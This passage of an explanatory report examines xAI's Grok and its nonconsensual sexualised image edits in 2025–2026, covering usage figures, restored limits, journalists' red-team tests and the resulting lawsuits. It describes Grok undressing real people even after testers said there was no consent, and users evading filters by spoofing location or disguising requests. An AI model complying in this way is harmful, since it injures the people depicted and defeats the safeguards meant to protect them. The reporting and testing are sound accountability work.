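New models bring in users as well, and Musk was promoting one in January. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, months before the companions or Spicy mode, people downloaded the app from the App Store more than a million times in less than a week. For one day it beat ChatGPT, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025). Grok's rise in the rankings after Ani launched is also hard to interpret, because xAI had unveiled Grok 4 only five days earlier.

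A chatbot could also grow without loose limits. Gemini's share of the app market rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent over the year in which Grok's rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent, although Google has many more ways to put its chatbot in front of people.

xAI could settle much of this from its own records. The most useful figures would be what people who joined in January first asked Grok to do, and how many were still using it a month later, compared with people who joined in November. If the looser limits brought them in, many would have started by editing a photo of somebody or turning on Spicy mode, and they would have used Grok less once xAI restricted those things. People who came because of the news would have tried a few things and left, whatever the rules were. Those who came for a new model would mostly have asked ordinary questions.

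Daily figures for each country would also help, because X promised in mid-January to block revealing edits of real people only where such images are illegal. If X applied the block and use fell more in those countries than elsewhere, the limits would be the likely cause. xAI has not published figures of either kind.

### How much of Grok's traffic is sexual?

In June 2026 Grace Kay and Theo Wayt of The Information reported an estimate by two recent xAI employees that "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other material unsuitable for work. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage on his technology blog. Kay and Wayt attributed much of the consumer demand for Grok's video tools to its looser content rules. They wrote that SpaceX had advertised the tools' popularity before its share sale without mentioning this.

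The employees' estimate has no published method, sample or period. They may have seen a company dashboard or generalised from the requests their own team handled. "Traffic" is also ambiguous. If it means requests, a small group of heavy users could account for most of it. Suppose 10 out of 100 users each ask for 100 sexual images a week, and the other 90 each ask 10 ordinary questions. Then 1,000 of the 1,900 requests (53 per cent) are sexual, although only 10 per cent of users make them.

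A less dramatic finding from the same report may be more reliable, because xAI had at least examined its own data. Bell (2026), in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, writes that an internal analysis found that a "significant proportion of requests" to Grok's coding model were for "porn or nude images", though the proportion is not public. Users had apparently discovered that this model was cheaper. People who go to the trouble of using a coding model to save money on pornography are probably regular customers rather than visitors who had read about a scandal.

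Apptopia found that 82 per cent of Grok's weekly users over six months were male. That could be because people use Grok heavily for pornography, but it could also be because Musk's admirers use it to argue about politics.

If the employees were even roughly right, looser limits very likely increased Grok's use. Some of the people who used Grok for sexual content would have used a stricter version for something else, but probably not enough to replace half its traffic. Role-play chats can also be long, so they would add a lot to user active seconds. The employees' account is better evidence than the January surge that sexual content helped Grok, because it concerns what people did with Grok once they had it.

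### Did the new users stay?

The figures below come from SpaceX's filing and several data firms. AIGazine, Social Media Today, Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) and the software company Panto report the firms' estimates.

| Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | Later in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads, by AppMagic's estimate | – | Over 20 million | 8.3 million in April | Social Media Today |
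| App downloads, by Similarweb's estimate | 11 million | 16 million | – | AIGazine |
| Monthly users of the app | 47 million | 60 million | – | AIGazine |
| Average daily users of the app | – | Second among chatbot apps | 13.9 million in March; 12.2 million in April (fifth) | Aaj News |
| Monthly visits to Grok's website | – | About 314 million | 298.6 million in February | Panto |
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features, including on X | 89 million | – | 117 million in March | SpaceX |

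Downloads clearly fell. April's total was probably lower than December's too, since even Similarweb, whose January estimate is lower than AppMagic's, put December's downloads at 11 million.

Use of Grok lasted somewhat longer. Visits to its website fell by 4.92 per cent in February (the table's January figure is calculated from this percentage), but visits per day rose by about 5 per cent because February has three fewer days than January. Use clearly declined in the spring. Between March and April, Grok's app lost about an eighth of its daily users worldwide, and its American daily users fell from 1.4 million to 1.1 million. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had all overtaken it by April, so this was not a general slump in chatbot use.

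SpaceX's count of monthly users rose from 89 million to 117 million, but this total can rise even while the Grok app loses regular users. It includes any registered person who used Grok's AI features at least once in 30 days, whether in Grok's own app or on X. Somebody who taps the Grok button under one post counts the same as somebody who talks to Ani every evening.

The March figure excludes people who tried Grok in January and never came back, so the growth SpaceX reported lasted at least until March. But it may have had little to do with the scandal. According to Panto, xAI told staff in September 2025 that Grok had 64 million monthly users. If xAI counted them the same way, Grok gained about 25 million users between September and the end of December, and 28 million in the next three months. Growth was only slightly faster in the second period, even though it included the whole January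 surge.

Subscriptions grew as well. At the end of March, 1.9 million people were paying for Grok and 4.4 million for X, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Revenue from these subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half as much as in the whole of 2025. X limited its image tool to paying users in the same quarter. This may have persuaded some people to subscribe, but the figures don't show how many did so for that reason rather than for a better chatbot or more attention for their posts on X.

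Grok remained a small business compared with its rivals. A Recon Analytics survey found that only 0.174 per cent of Americans paid for it in the second quarter, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Still, ICT Business reports that growth in Grok and X subscriptions helped raise the AI division's revenue that quarter. This suggests that Grok was keeping or gaining paying customers while its free audience shrank.

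Later revenue is a poor measure of Grok's popularity because it includes income from computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported $7.56 billion for the AI division in the third quarter, nearly three times the previous quarter's figure. In December 2026, *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Grok's growth had "largely stalled", while Gemini and Claude were gaining quickly on ChatGPT.

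### What did the growth cost?

Free users are expensive because every image takes computing power. Musk wrote in January that heavy use was slowing Grok down and that xAI was bringing more computers online. SpaceX reported that the AI division had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter. If all 1.9 million Grok subscribers paid the American minimum of $10 a month, they would bring in $57 million a quarter. Most of the loss presumably came from building data centres and training models rather than from generating pictures of people in bikinis, but the temporary increase in free users did not reduce it.

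The scandal also led some countries to block Grok for a time. Republic World describes a "wave of international bans and restrictions", but there is no public data on how many users Grok lost as a result. The fall in downloads may be partly due to these blocks, and not only to people losing interest.

Commercial damage would show most obviously in X's advertising. WIRED reported that ad sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, and that SpaceX called the fall temporary and attributed it to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. That may be true, but companies also had an obvious reason not to want their ads next to such images. Even if the images caused the whole fall, the rise in subscription revenue was larger, before counting any fines or legal costs.

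Business customers may matter more in the long run. The Wall Street Journal found that Grok lagged far behind its rivals in corporate adoption, Social Media Today reports. Companies might well avoid a chatbot known for pornography, but they might also just prefer a better product. Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". Bell found no clear sign that the scandal had affected xAI's contracts with American agencies and the military.

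## Which limits did xAI restore, and did they hold?

Between 9 January and 19 March 2026, xAI restored some of the limits on Grok's image tools, one part of the product at a time. The restored limits worked fairly well on Grok's public X account, which had produced most of the notorious pictures, but much less well where only the user could see the result.

### What changed, and where

The first restriction appeared overnight between 8 and 9 January. When people without a subscription asked Grok's account for an image, it replied that only paying subscribers could get one and gave them a link to subscribe, KEYT reports. Anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on pictures posted to X, or Grok's app or website, without paying. The account's limit may not have fully worked at first, since some non-paying users claimed they could still get images from it, according to Social Media Today.

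X went further late on 14 January, a few hours after Musk had publicly defended Grok. Its statement contained two separate blocks, which many news reports ran together:

- Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This block covered paying users too, and in the wording that CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) quotes, it applied "globally".
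- X would also "geoblock" pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, meaning that it would refuse to generate them for users in certain places. This block covered both the account and the version of Grok built into X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". xAI would do the same in the Grok app, Siddiqui and colleagues report.

Limiting the second block to places "where it's illegal" left a large gap. In a country with no law against such pictures, or with a law that covered only nudity, X was promising only that the public account would not edit people's photos in this way. People there could keep making the same pictures in the app without xAI breaking its word. X did not name the places where the second block would apply, so people could not easily tell whether they were supposed to be protected.

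Musk also qualified the limits in the United States, where users who turned on Grok's adult settings could still make topless images of imaginary adults, but not of real people. Grok therefore has to work out whether the person in a picture exists, which a ban on all nudity would not require.

By 19 March xAI had also closed free image generation in the app and on the website. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reports that free users were told to subscribe and that paying customers complained xAI had cut their quotas by as much as 80 per cent. Some Reddit users guessed that deepfakes and lawsuits had prompted the change. According to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026), xAI made no official announcement, but an employee confirmed that the tool would be for paying users only "in the near term", and a news account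 on X attributed the change to user growth. Musk had also said earlier that free access would be temporary. Cost was probably the main motive, since a company worried mainly about abuse would have had little reason to cut the quotas of paying customers making ordinary videos. The change still closed the biggest gap that January's restrictions had left.

| Where people used Grok | From 9 January | After the statement of 14 January | By 19 March |
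|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Paying users only | Paying users only; no revealing edits of real people anywhere | Same |
| "Edit image" button on X | Free | Still free on 15 January; the local block may have covered it | Unclear |
| Grok app | Free | Free; local block promised | Paying users only |
| Grok website | Free | Free; no specific promise | Paying users only |

### What testers found

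The morning after X's statement, Associated Press reporters could still edit images without paying, through the button on X as well as the app and website, and a free account in California produced pictures of people in bikinis (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). The Post found that Americans could still make revealing pictures of real people in the Grok app. Neither result shows that X broke its promise, because it had promised so little for users in the United States.

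Reuters ran the most thorough test. Six men and three women on its staff, in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results.

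| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82 per cent) | 29 (67 per cent) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok complied less often in the second batch, but the numbers are so small that the drop could be chance, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had changed anything between the two batches.

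Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures over the two batches. In the others, it gave no reply, showed a generic error message or produced a picture of somebody else. A filter may have caused some of these, but others could have been ordinary malfunctions.

The reporters were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often Grok complied with requests from the public. But they also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so the requests can't have been very hard to identify as abusive.

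On 26 January CBS News tested Grok on a device in Britain, using photos of one of its reporters, who had consented. CBS also made the device appear to be in Belgium and the United States. Grok produced revealing edits for all three locations, both in the free app and through the Grok tool for verified users on X. A false location may not get past every kind of geoblock, but the British test used the device's real location.

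In the same exchange, Grok said it did not know who was in the photo and would therefore treat the edit as "creative fiction". Grok's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how xAI built it. If the explanation is accurate, though, Grok was treating anyone it did not recognise as imaginary, and Musk's distinction between real and imaginary adults would protect hardly anyone except celebrities.

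The safeguards may also have worked less well for men than for women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported on a test by The Verge in which Grok kept undressing men after the new limits. Perhaps xAI had aimed its fixes at the requests in the news, most of which concerned women.

Grok's public account did much better. The Reuters reporters noted that it was producing far fewer sexualised images than before, and the sharp fall that AI Forensics measured in the share of revealing images supports this. The fall had happened by 13–14 January, but X did not announce its block until late on the 14th. A paywall alone would reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the revealing share only if free users had been keener on such pictures than paying users. X had quite possibly begun blocking these edits a few days before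 it said so.

The block on the account still did not fully hold. Most of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed from February and March should have been impossible under a rule that X had described as global.

In June, WIRED found that Grok's image tool was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports dozens of images and videos. Some were obviously stylised and others looked like photographs. They depicted celebrities, at least one member of Congress, and Ashley St. Clair, who had been suing xAI over such images since January. After WIRED asked about the material, some of it became unavailable, and X deleted several posts for breaking its rules.

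Dozens of items are far fewer than the millions of images from January, and WIRED's finding does not establish how often Grok was still making them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also reports that researchers thought the filters had reduced undressing. But hosting is in some ways easier to control than generation. xAI could search its own site for pictures of very famous women at any time after they were made, yet it seems to have removed these only when a journalist asked. According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner said in June that he had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

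None of these results shows how Grok behaves at the end of 2026. In November, Virginia alleged in its lawsuit that X's January statement was misleading because people could still make nonconsensual images in the app and on the website afterward. Rankin notes that the suit draws heavily on news reports, so it is not a new test of Grok.

### How well does Musk's defence fit the results?

Musk gave his fullest defence on 14 January, shortly before X's announcement, in a post that Social Media Today quotes at length. He wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that it refuses illegal requests, and that its operating principle is to obey the law of each country or state. He said that xAI immediately fixes any failures that come from "adversarial hacking", and that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. He had also dismissed much of the criticism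 as an attempt to censor X.

Musk's claim about naked underage images is narrower than it sounds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for children doesn't contradict it, because the estimate wasn't limited to nudes. Two earlier reports are harder to reconcile with it. A week before Musk's post, WIRED reported that AI Forensics had analyzed about 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app, and had judged almost a tenth to be photorealistic sexual material showing people who looked very young. Looking young doesn't prove that someone is underage, especially when the person is generated. But some xAI workers had also told Business Insider in 2025 that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. Musk may not have known about either report, in which case his statement was true but is little evidence of what Grok had made.

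A company can control which requests its product fulfils, even though it can't control what people type. Like Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini act on users' requests, but they turned down the ones that Reuters made.

Musk's claim that Grok obeys local law is harder to assess, because legality can depend on things that a picture doesn't show. A woman can legally ask for a picture of herself in a bikini, but in some places a colleague who asks for the same picture without her consent may be committing a crime. A lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain can face prosecution for creating nonconsensual sexualised images. Yet Grok complied with a request from a London-based reporter who had said plainly that the man in the photo did not consent. The reporters were using photos of one another for a test, so they probably broke no law, but Grok had no way to detect that. If it was applying British law,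 it failed to account for the lack of consent, which was the most relevant fact it had been given.

"Adversarial hacking" is a poor description of the January tests too, because the testers at Reuters told Grok that there was no consent. It fits some of the material from June better, since InternetUA reports that users had by then learned to disguise their requests. Every AI company has to deal with disguised requests, and it would be unfair to expect xAI to stop every determined user.

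The promise to fix problems immediately did not hold up well in January. Reuters began its second batch of requests five days after it first asked xAI for comment, and Grok still fulfilled two thirds of them. xAI answered detailed questions from both Reuters and CBS with an apparently automatic message, "Legacy media lies," and did not identify an error in either test.

The company has also said that it punishes offenders. Besides promising suspensions in early January, X said it would work with the police "as necessary", Ars Technica reports. Later that month, X said it reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to law enforcement, again "as necessary". The Decoder pointed out that X had not explained the phrase. The reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI described to Senator Grassley support at least part of this claim. There is much less evidence of enforcement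 when the victims are adults. The most active accounts in Fontana and colleagues' study had each offended repeatedly, in public, over a few weeks.

By November the company was firmer. It told the Associated Press that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok, and that it notified the police when people tried to break its safeguards to create them. This policy is better than Musk's in January because it depends on consent, not only on local law. But "explicit" may not cover the bikini pictures that caused most of the trouble.

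### Did the paywall monetise abuse?

The most common criticism of the January paywall was that X had started charging for abuse instead of stopping it. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called it "the monetisation of abuse". The Prime Minister's office said the paywall turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", Holyrood reports. Virginia makes a similar allegation in its lawsuit.

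X replied that payment would help it hold abusers accountable. This is partly reasonable, because police could request the names and payment details that subscribers have given the company, whereas an anonymous free account may be untraceable. Having to pay also puts off people who are only joining in with a craze. Pickering conceded that the change might slightly reduce the number of images and make offenders easier to trace, but she thought this little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that the paywall was "a blunt instrument" and that a month's subscription was not a robust solution.

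The critics' description of Grok's account was accurate from 9 January until X began blocking revealing edits. When people without a subscription asked the account to undress somebody, it replied with a link to subscribe, and X had not said that it would refuse the same request from a subscriber. The criticism was weaker after X banned such edits on the account for everyone, though CBS found that verified users could still make them with Grok on X.

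X probably didn't earn much from this. The Nation (2026) puts a subscription at $8 a month, so even 100,000 people subscribing only to undress people in images would have brought in $800,000 a month, which is tiny compared with the AI division's losses. Few people needed to subscribe anyway, because the edit button, the app and the website were still free.

Those free routes also undermined X's argument. Anyone who wanted to avoid being identified could use one of them, so in January the paywall made abusers easier to trace only if they chose the one route that required payment. The argument became much stronger in March, when xAI closed the app and website to free users, but from then on anyone who used either to make such pictures was also a paying customer.

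## What have regulators and courts done?

Three American states and the city of Baltimore have sued Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, as have several people who appear in them. Regulators in Europe and Canada have also opened cases. The American suits are at an early stage, and apart from a dispute over a Minnesota law, the main rulings so far concern procedure, such as which court should hear a case. Few of the suits depend on why xAI loosened its limits. A state can win a consumer protection case by proving that a company misled people, without proving its motive.

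### Did the companies mislead the public?

American states have laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Lawyers could easily apply these laws to Grok, because X and xAI both had published rules against nonconsensual sexual images while Grok was making large numbers of them.

In January 2026, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote jointly to xAI. They wanted the company to remove the images it had already made, act against users who had generated illegal ones, and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office. None of X's January restrictions gave that choice to the person who posted a photo. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI his own letter on 16 January telling it to stop immediately, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease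 and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. Such letters don't force a company to act, but they make it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. Arizona also opened an investigation, according to *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico signed the joint letter and sued about ten months later. Baltimore had already sued in March.

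| Plaintiff | Filed | Law | What the plaintiff wants | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 24 March 2026 | City Consumer Protection Ordinance | A penalty for each violation, restitution, profits, an injunction | X, xAI and SpaceX |
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 for each wilful violation, profits, an injunction | Musk's companies |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | State consumer protection law | Similar to Virginia | Musk's companies |
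| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Unfair Practices Act | $5,000 for each wilful violation, profits, an injunction | Musk and his companies |

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, makes the plainest allegation that the companies acted deliberately. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he wrote in the complaint, which Rankin quotes. In a statement the day he filed it, he said they had "prioritized growth and engagement over safety". The Post had reported something very similar in February, and Jones may have relied on that reporting, since both the Virginia and Oregon suits draw heavily on investigative journalism. His view of the motive therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the Post's.

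Some of Jones's evidence comes from xAI itself, including the instruction to "assume good intent". He also points out that xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI wrote that in November 2023, when Grok produced only text and "spicy" probably meant rude or politically incorrect. The line is good evidence that xAI always marketed Grok as having looser limits than its rivals, but Spicy mode, which Jones also cites, is far better evidence that it marketed sexual content.

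Virginia's statute treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal. The state could therefore collect penalties for thousands of wilful violations without proving that anyone at xAI meant to permit the images.

How much the companies might pay depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. At $2,500 each, 1,000 violations would cost $2.5 million, a negligible sum for SpaceX. About 142,000 violations would cost $354 million, the amount SpaceX recorded in August for probable losses in all its disputes.

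The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) indicates how a plaintiff might reach a number that large. The city scales the number of American X users to its own population and estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have accounts. It argues that Grok's pictures, or the risk of appearing in one, affected all of them. But many account holders rarely open the app, and the estimate does not establish how many residents saw such an image or relied on X's rules.

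The city's basic claim of deception is fairly strong. Its lawyers quote Senate testimony from January 2024 in which Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, promised "zero tolerance" for material featuring child sexual exploitation and said this could include computer-generated images. X also told users that it allowed only consensual adult nudity. The lawyers compare these promises with what Grok's account was posting two years later.

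Baltimore's lawyers were less careful with other evidence. They say the companies promised that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but their footnote cites a website that does not appear to belong to xAI. If an outsider wrote the page, the companies can't have deceived anyone with it. The lawyers also treat the "lapses in safeguards" post of 2 January as an admission by the companies, although Grok wrote it. And they say the 3 million images reported by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were made in the eleven days after Musk shared his bikini picture, but that period began two days before he shared it.

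The city alleges that by commenting "Perfect" on that picture, Musk was in effect advertising Grok's ability to undress people. The picture was of Musk himself, so the comment is poor evidence that he approved of using Grok to undress strangers. It is better evidence for the city's narrower point that millions of his followers learned what the tool could do and saw its owner enjoying it.

Baltimore's argument about engagement focuses on the paywall. The city alleges that the companies put "revenue generation and user engagement" ahead of public safety by reserving image tools for subscribers while the controversy was drawing attention to X. It cites X executives celebrating record engagement that month. It does not allege that Musk ordered looser limits in 2025 to attract users.

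Baltimore also argues that the practice was unfair, whether or not it was deceptive, because people cannot reasonably avoid a tool that can make sexual images of them without their involvement. This argument fits the victims' situation much better than the deception claim, which is about broken promises, because a stranger can undress a woman in a photo even if she has never read X's rules and has no account.

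### Why New Mexico sued Musk personally

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Musk and xAI in Santa Fe on 1 December, as Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. He alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in the state without their consent, and that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X "without notice or consent", according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

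Torrez also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making CSAM and nonconsensual images, even when users had not asked for them, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). If Torrez can prove this, it would be much stronger evidence than the Post's report that X's safety teams had warned unnamed managers, because it would show that Musk himself was warned.

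MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports that Torrez accuses the companies of ignoring "years of warnings", but Bot Mutiny notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. Grok has made images only since August 2024, so any warnings about them before the surge of December 2025 must have come within about sixteen months. Torrez may be including warnings from 2026, when the problem was already widely known.

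It is also unclear where he learned of the warnings. State attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, so his office may have seen messages that no reporter has seen. Or it may have relied on the same articles as Virginia and Oregon.

Suing Musk personally makes the case harder to win but could reveal much more. Owning a company does not usually make someone liable for what it does, so New Mexico would normally have to show that Musk took part in the unlawful practices, or that he controlled them and knew about them. To show this, the state's lawyers can ask the court for his messages about Grok's limits and question him under oath. A settlement could prevent any of this from becoming public. As these reports describe it, the case is more about ignored warnings and missing safeguards than engagement, but the messages might still settle whether Musk loosened the limits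 to attract users.

### Was Grok a defective product?

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January, alleging that Grok altered real photographs of her to make sexual images. She had asked xAI publicly and privately to remove the images and alleges that it failed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She also alleges that the companies retaliated by cutting off her income from X.

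Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product and that xAI is strictly liable for it. Under strict liability, she would have to prove that a design defect harmed her, but not that anyone at xAI was careless.

A common way to prove that a design is defective is to point to a safer one that the maker could reasonably have used. Someone hurt when a ladder collapsed, for example, might show that a rival's ladder has a cheap locking brace. For Grok, the obvious comparison is with ChatGPT or Gemini, which refused the requests that Grok fulfilled for Reuters. Of the American legal theories, this one depends most directly on xAI's safeguards, but it is less certain to apply because courts have often hesitated to treat software or information as a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots.

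*Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Berger Montague filed in a federal court in San José on 23 January, makes the comparison one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | How it works | What the lawyers allege about xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The company removes sexual and abusive images before the model learns from them | It did not use the industry's standard methods |
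| Red teaming | Outside experts try to defeat the safeguards before release | It did not do enough of this |
| Filtering requests | A program stops a suspicious request from reaching the image generator | It did not do this properly on X |
| System prompt | The company tells the model what to refuse | It banned CSAM but not deepfakes of women |

The lawyers list image classifiers as a last line of defence. For each of the first three safeguards in the table, they claim that if xAI had used it properly, the deepfakes "would never have been created". This is too confident, because filters miss things and other companies' safeguards sometimes fail. It is much easier to believe that xAI could have prevented most of the images.

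The lawyers' most useful evidence is the system prompt, because xAI published it. In its instructions for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025, xAI told the model that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless it was instructed otherwise. The lawyers take this to mean that xAI programmed Grok to make any adult content users requested, including deepfakes. That is a stretch, because the line sets a default and xAI's usage policy banned pornographic images of real people. But it is hard to see how xAI could have written the line by accident.

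The complaint also cites a public post by a senior xAI employee on 24 July 2025, eleven days before the company released Imagine, its most permissive image tool. The employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When a user, apparently astonished, asked whether xAI did safety at all, he replied, "working on it." The footnote links to the account of Norman Mu, one of the three senior employees who announced in December that they were leaving. The job advertisement suggests that a person responsible for safety thought his team was too small shortly before the launch, though it was not a warning about undressing.

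The lawyers make a stronger claim about money than Baltimore does. They say every X user got the image tool on 24 December, and they call the period from then until 8 January a "free trial" that tempted people to subscribe. xAI seems unlikely to have planned this, because the trial would have ended just as governments were threatening to act. But the lawyers may be right that some people subscribed to keep making such images.

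They also allege that requests "did not slow down" after the paywall, and cite an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on 9 January. That is less than a quarter of the 6,700 an hour that Genevieve Oh had counted a few days earlier. The two estimates may have used different methods, but they hardly support the claim that requests did not slow down.

The case now has four plaintiffs, all using pseudonyms, and Musk is not a defendant. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them, including a man from New Jersey, found that Grok had altered photos they posted on X in the first days of January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make abusive images of her as a child. He did not share them on X, so her claim concerns images Grok makes in private.

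So far the two sides have mostly argued about procedure. xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to move the case to northern Texas, where X's terms of service have required users to sue since November 2024. It argued that the three X users had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use the network. Their lawyers replied that the company had not shown what each person saw when signing up. The New Jersey man joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind him to future changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice of court looked like "a form of judge shopping", since X's headquarters are in a different Texas district. xAI pointed out that three judges in the San José court's district had already enforced the clause.

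The plaintiffs have won the main procedural disputes. In July the judge allowed them to remain anonymous because their fears of retaliation were reasonable, as Gina Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. On 28 September he refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling concerned whether Grok was defective.

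xAI has used the same terms of service to sue St. Clair in Texas. It argues that she broke them by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The company may be entitled to enforce its contract, but any woman who considers complaining about an image that Grok made of her now knows that xAI might sue her.

Teenagers in Tennessee have also sued xAI, and a separate proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI reused abusive images as training data. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim that tests whether an AI developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

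### Does Section 230 cover images that Grok makes?

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. If someone libels a neighbour on X, the neighbour can sue that person, but normally not X. However, the protection applies only to information from "another" provider, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider.

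When Grok undresses someone in a photo, one person supplied the photo, another typed the request, and Grok generated the new image. xAI could argue that the person who typed the request is the author, as they would be if they had used ordinary editing software. Courts have often protected websites that offer "neutral tools", such as a search box, which people can use illegally without the website's help. The plaintiffs can answer that the user typed only a few words and xAI's model produced the rest. On X, the company's own account then published the result.

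The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, since "in part" is an easy standard to meet and Grok usually added the illegal part of the picture. Baltimore's lawyers clearly wrote their complaint with this in mind, calling Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool".

The San José rulings up to the end of September did not decide this question. The most relevant decision is in *Bouck*, a case against Meta involving advertising, where a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten, an American law firm, cautions in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true at that stage, and that its decision does not bind other courts. xAI could also argue that its case is different because it concerns photographs altered to undress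 people, not advertisements.

Virginia and the other governments can partly avoid the question of who authored the pictures, because Section 230 does not protect a company's own false statements. For example, it would not protect X for telling users that it had blocked certain edits if it had not. Section 230 also does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions.

### xAI's argument that users are to blame

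xAI's position has consistently been that the people who ask for illegal images are responsible for them. In November it said that attempting to create such material was a serious crime and that those who did so "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law", Rankin reports.

American criminal law partly supports this argument. The Take It Down Act punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but that duty took effect only in May 2026, four months after the surge. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably would not apply to most of the bikini pictures.

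Politicians sometimes described the Act as broader than it was. It does not punish someone merely for making an image, and in January it did not yet require X to take images down. Berger Montague's lawyers quote Representative Maria Salazar, who sponsored the Act, as saying that month that it was "illegal to make, share, OR keep these images up".

In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate CSAM, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Other people are suing xAI over the same sort of material, and Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out how awkward this is.

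However, the man in South Carolina and xAI could both be to blame. If a bar serves a man ten whiskies and hands him his car keys, he is responsible for driving drunk, but the bar may be liable too. Similarly, a court could find that the South Carolina man did what xAI alleges without clearing the company. It would still have to consider whether xAI could have made Grok refuse.

### What are European and Canadian regulators investigating?

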